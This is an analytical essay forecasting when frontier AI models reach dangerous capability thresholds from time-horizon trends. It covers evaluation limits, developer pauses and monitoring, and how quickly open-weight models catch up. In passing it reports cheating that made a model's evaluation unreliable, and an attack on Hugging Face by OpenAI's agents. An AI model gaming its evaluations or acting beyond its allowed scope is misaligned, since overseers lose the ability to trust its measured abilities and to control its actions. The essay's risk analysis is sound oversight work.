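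GPT-6 Astra remained below OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement. It fixed 78% of a set of real bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve, but OpenAI treats only a higher score as a sign of High capability. Three days after releasing the model, OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern". The two judgments are compatible, since the High threshold corresponds to a mid-career engineer, which is a higher bar than an intern.

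### From a score to an effect

These thresholds describe what a model could do in the world, and none includes a time horizon or a benchmark score. Anthropic says in its policy that it can't yet give much detail about which tests it will use to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

A forecaster therefore has to assume how the length of projects AI can do relates to dangerous capabilities, for example that AI could replace a company's researchers once it can do ten-week projects half the time. That assumption could be wrong about the length of the projects, the success rate or whether project length is what matters. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay from June 2026, extrapolates only the length of tasks. It suggests that in 2026 AI could do tasks that take a skilled person days, and in 2027 tasks that take weeks. GPT-6 Astra's horizon of about a work week by September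 fits that forecast, but the forecast doesn't cover whether models that can do weeks of work would double the pace of AI research.

OpenAI's descriptions of its own thresholds have also varied. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, from December 2025, listed the ability to build working attacks on well-defended systems from previously unknown flaws as one sign of High capability. That is close to the framework's definition of Critical, except that a Critical model has to do it on many systems and without human help. Forecasters working from the two documents could reasonably have predicted quite different dates for High.

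### How much time is left?

Suppose someone does settle on a horizon that corresponds to a threshold. The number of doublings needed is

n = log₂(threshold horizon / current horizon)

and the time left is n multiplied by the doubling time. If the threshold is ten times the current horizon, n is log₂(10), or 3.32. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, models would get there in 12 months. At the older rate of seven months, they would need 23.

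The table starts from a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, roughly that of GPT-6 Astra.

| Horizon the threshold requires | Doublings needed | Time at 3.6 months each | Time at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of work (167 hours) | 2.1 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Ten weeks (400 hours) | 3.3 | 12 months | 23 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | 20 months | 40 months |
| Five years (10,000 hours) | 8.0 | 29 months | 56 months |

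If the starting horizon is off by a factor of two, the date shifts by one doubling time, which is 3.6 months at the faster rate and seven at the slower one. Two other uncertainties matter more. For the ten-week threshold, the choice between the two doubling times changes the date by 11 months. Whether the threshold requires a month of work or a year changes it by 13 months at the faster rate and 25 at the slower one.

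The arrival date also depends on the required success rate and the kind of work involved. GPT-5's 80% horizon was less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. If that ratio still holds, a dangerous use that needs 80% reliability would arrive almost nine months later than the table suggests at the faster rate. Horizons seem to be about 18 times shorter on the tasks OpenAI's researchers give to agents than on METR's tests. If the threshold refers to work like those tasks, the delay would be about 15 months.

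Combining some of these uncertainties gives a range of about three and a half years. Models would reach a one-month threshold around January 2027 if the faster rate holds and their current horizon is really 80 hours. They would reach a one-year threshold in the summer of 2030 if the slower rate holds and their current horizon is only 20 hours.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, starting at 3.6 months, models would reach the one-year horizon in about 16 months instead of 20. A deliberate slowdown would make the dates later.

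OpenAI's move from High to Critical in cybersecurity shows how much a forecast depends on the time horizon assumed for each capability level. Suppose that in February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as High, a forecaster had guessed that Critical would require a cyber time horizon ten times as long. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, that would have taken almost 16 months, until about June 2027. OpenAI moved to Critical after only seven months. The models did improve faster than AISI's trend, but the gap between the two levels may also have been much smaller than it sounds.

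### When the trend replaces a measurement

Evaluators sometimes use the trend to judge how dangerous a new model is, as well as to predict future ones. In November 2025, METR called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max an on-trend, low-risk improvement. It had also measured the model's horizon at between 75 and 350 minutes, and the trend served as a check on that measurement. By the summer of 2026, evaluators were relying on the trend partly in place of a measurement.

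Cheating made METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable, so METR relied on the long-term trend and OpenAI's other benchmark scores instead. It inferred from these that the model could not fully automate AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

In June, METR could not find the limit of Claude Mythos 5's abilities with its tasks, and it similarly called the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance.

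This reasoning is partly circular. Suppose an evaluator thinks a new model is 90% likely to be on trend and 10% likely to be far above it. If the model passes tests that either kind of model would pass, the odds should stay at nine to one. The tests can show that the model isn't below the trend, but not that it isn't above it. If evaluators keep assuming that models they can't measure are on trend, they could miss an acceleration just when it matters most. (METR didn't publish a horizon for either model as a reliable measurement, so at least these judgments haven't made its trend line look smoother.)

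The starting odds were also harder to set than usual in June, because Claude Mythos Preview had been well above the earlier cybersecurity trend two months before. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about that model, argues that larger or better pretraining probably caused much of the jump and that progress might slow again afterwards. An evaluator who agreed would expect less from Mythos 5 than one who thought the pace had permanently increased, so it isn't clear what "on trend" meant then.

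METR's other evidence was the mistakes Mythos 5 made on difficult tasks and a small amount of information from Anthropic that supported METR's reading. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It said a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

Direct evidence of weaknesses like these is more useful than the trend, because it could have come out differently. Information from developers can also help, but relying on it makes the outside evaluation dependent on the company it is supposed to check.

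Developers have the same difficulty with their own tests. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the model had saturated most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the argument relied on other evidence, including a staff survey. According to Webull, a trading platform that carries company news, Anthropic was less confident by August that AI had not doubled the pace of its research, because its most concrete tests were saturating.

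### Less warning

METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Between June 9 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released eight new frontier models or model families, about one every three weeks. An evaluator who spent two weeks on each would have needed 16 of those 23 weeks just for these releases, leaving seven for testing other companies' models and building new tests.

A test can become too easy while it is being built. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy. At the rate AISI estimated in February, cyber horizons would have slightly more than doubled in that time. When AISI first tried GPT-6 Astra on the range, the model solved it in every completed run. Evaluators therefore have to forecast what models will be able to do by the time a test is ready, and design the test for those models.

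OpenAI had little notice that one of its models might have Critical cyber capabilities. On July 9, it published its judgment that GPT-5.6 did not. On August 7, 29 days later, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra did, based on tests from the previous few days. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on September 1 and released Astra on September 3.

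The company did slow down in between. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models, and new monitoring that uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it monitors. The pause came after the evidence about Astra and the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until August 28. So OpenAI had to design and install many of its safeguards in a few weeks, while parts of the work they were meant to protect were paused.

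If models improve faster, developers have to act when models are further from a threshold to get the same warning. When horizons double every seven months, a developer that wants six months' warning has to act when its best model reaches 55% of the threshold horizon. When they double every 3.6 months, it has to act at 31%. At that faster pace, if the model's true horizon is twice the measured one, the developer gets 2.4 months' warning instead of six.

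Developers can prepare for a dangerous capability before they measure it. In December 2025, OpenAI said it was planning as though every new model could reach High in cybersecurity, because scores had risen so quickly. The first such model came out about two months later. Using the trend to prepare early is much safer than using it to argue that a model is harmless. If the forecast is too high, the developer has prepared sooner than necessary, which costs money and inconveniences some users.

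### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's wording, "observe or expect", similarly lets it act on a forecast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how quickly the company's public position changed. In an amended prospectus, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for doubling AI progress. In a second amendment on November 10, it said that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

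The day before, Anthropic had published its testing report for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said it didn't think the model met the threshold but wasn't certain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since this one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed the threshold, but it agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low. The concern is that if AI doubles the pace of research, every other dangerous capability could arrive sooner. Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical AI development, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews.

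ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasted METR's estimate that the pace had doubled with calls to slow down from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A company must be able to measure its pace to control it, and Anthropic has begun to publish research on how to do this, including Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. A company that limited only pretraining loss would have missed the large gain from GPT-4o to o3, because much of it came from reinforcement learning.

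A combined index covers both kinds of progress but is too noisy to guide month-to-month decisions. METR's trend for Anthropic rises by about 29 points a year, and a single model's score on an index of this kind is uncertain by about three points, or more than five weeks of progress at that rate. One new score therefore couldn't show whether Anthropic had slowed down for a month.

### How soon everyone else catches up

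OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards apply only to models they control. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it without the original monitoring, and the developer can't take it back. AISI's latest estimate is that open-weight models are four to seven months behind frontier models in cybersecurity, and Lyptus Research's estimate is similar.

If open-weight models still lag by four to seven months, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. It could take longer, because both estimates of the lag predate Astra and come from tests that may be a poor guide to performance in long attacks, where small differences in reliability matter more.

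The same lag in months also means a larger difference in ability when progress is faster. With a six-month lag, open-weight models' horizons would be a little over half as long as the leaders' if horizons doubled every seven months, but less than a third as long if they doubled every 3.6 months. Faster progress therefore gives defenders with access to the best models a bigger advantage over attackers who have to use open ones, though it doesn't give the defenders more time.

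Falling costs also spread these abilities. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. GPT-6 Astra's median cost to solve Zero Energy was $429. At Epoch's rate, the same result would cost about $33 a year later, and $10,000 would pay for about 300 attempts instead of 23. The median cost fell faster than that at first, reaching $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra in under 11 weeks. Epoch's rate would have cut it only to about $250 in that time.

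The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now, Constantin reports. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and the range had no human defenders, so the results don't show that OpenAI's customers could break into a well-run company today. But an organisation that needs a year to replace its old systems can't wait for that proof. If it had started on the day AISI published the results, it would finish in December 2027. Judging by the open-weight lag, attackers could have a model like GPT-6 Astra without safeguards at least eight months before then.
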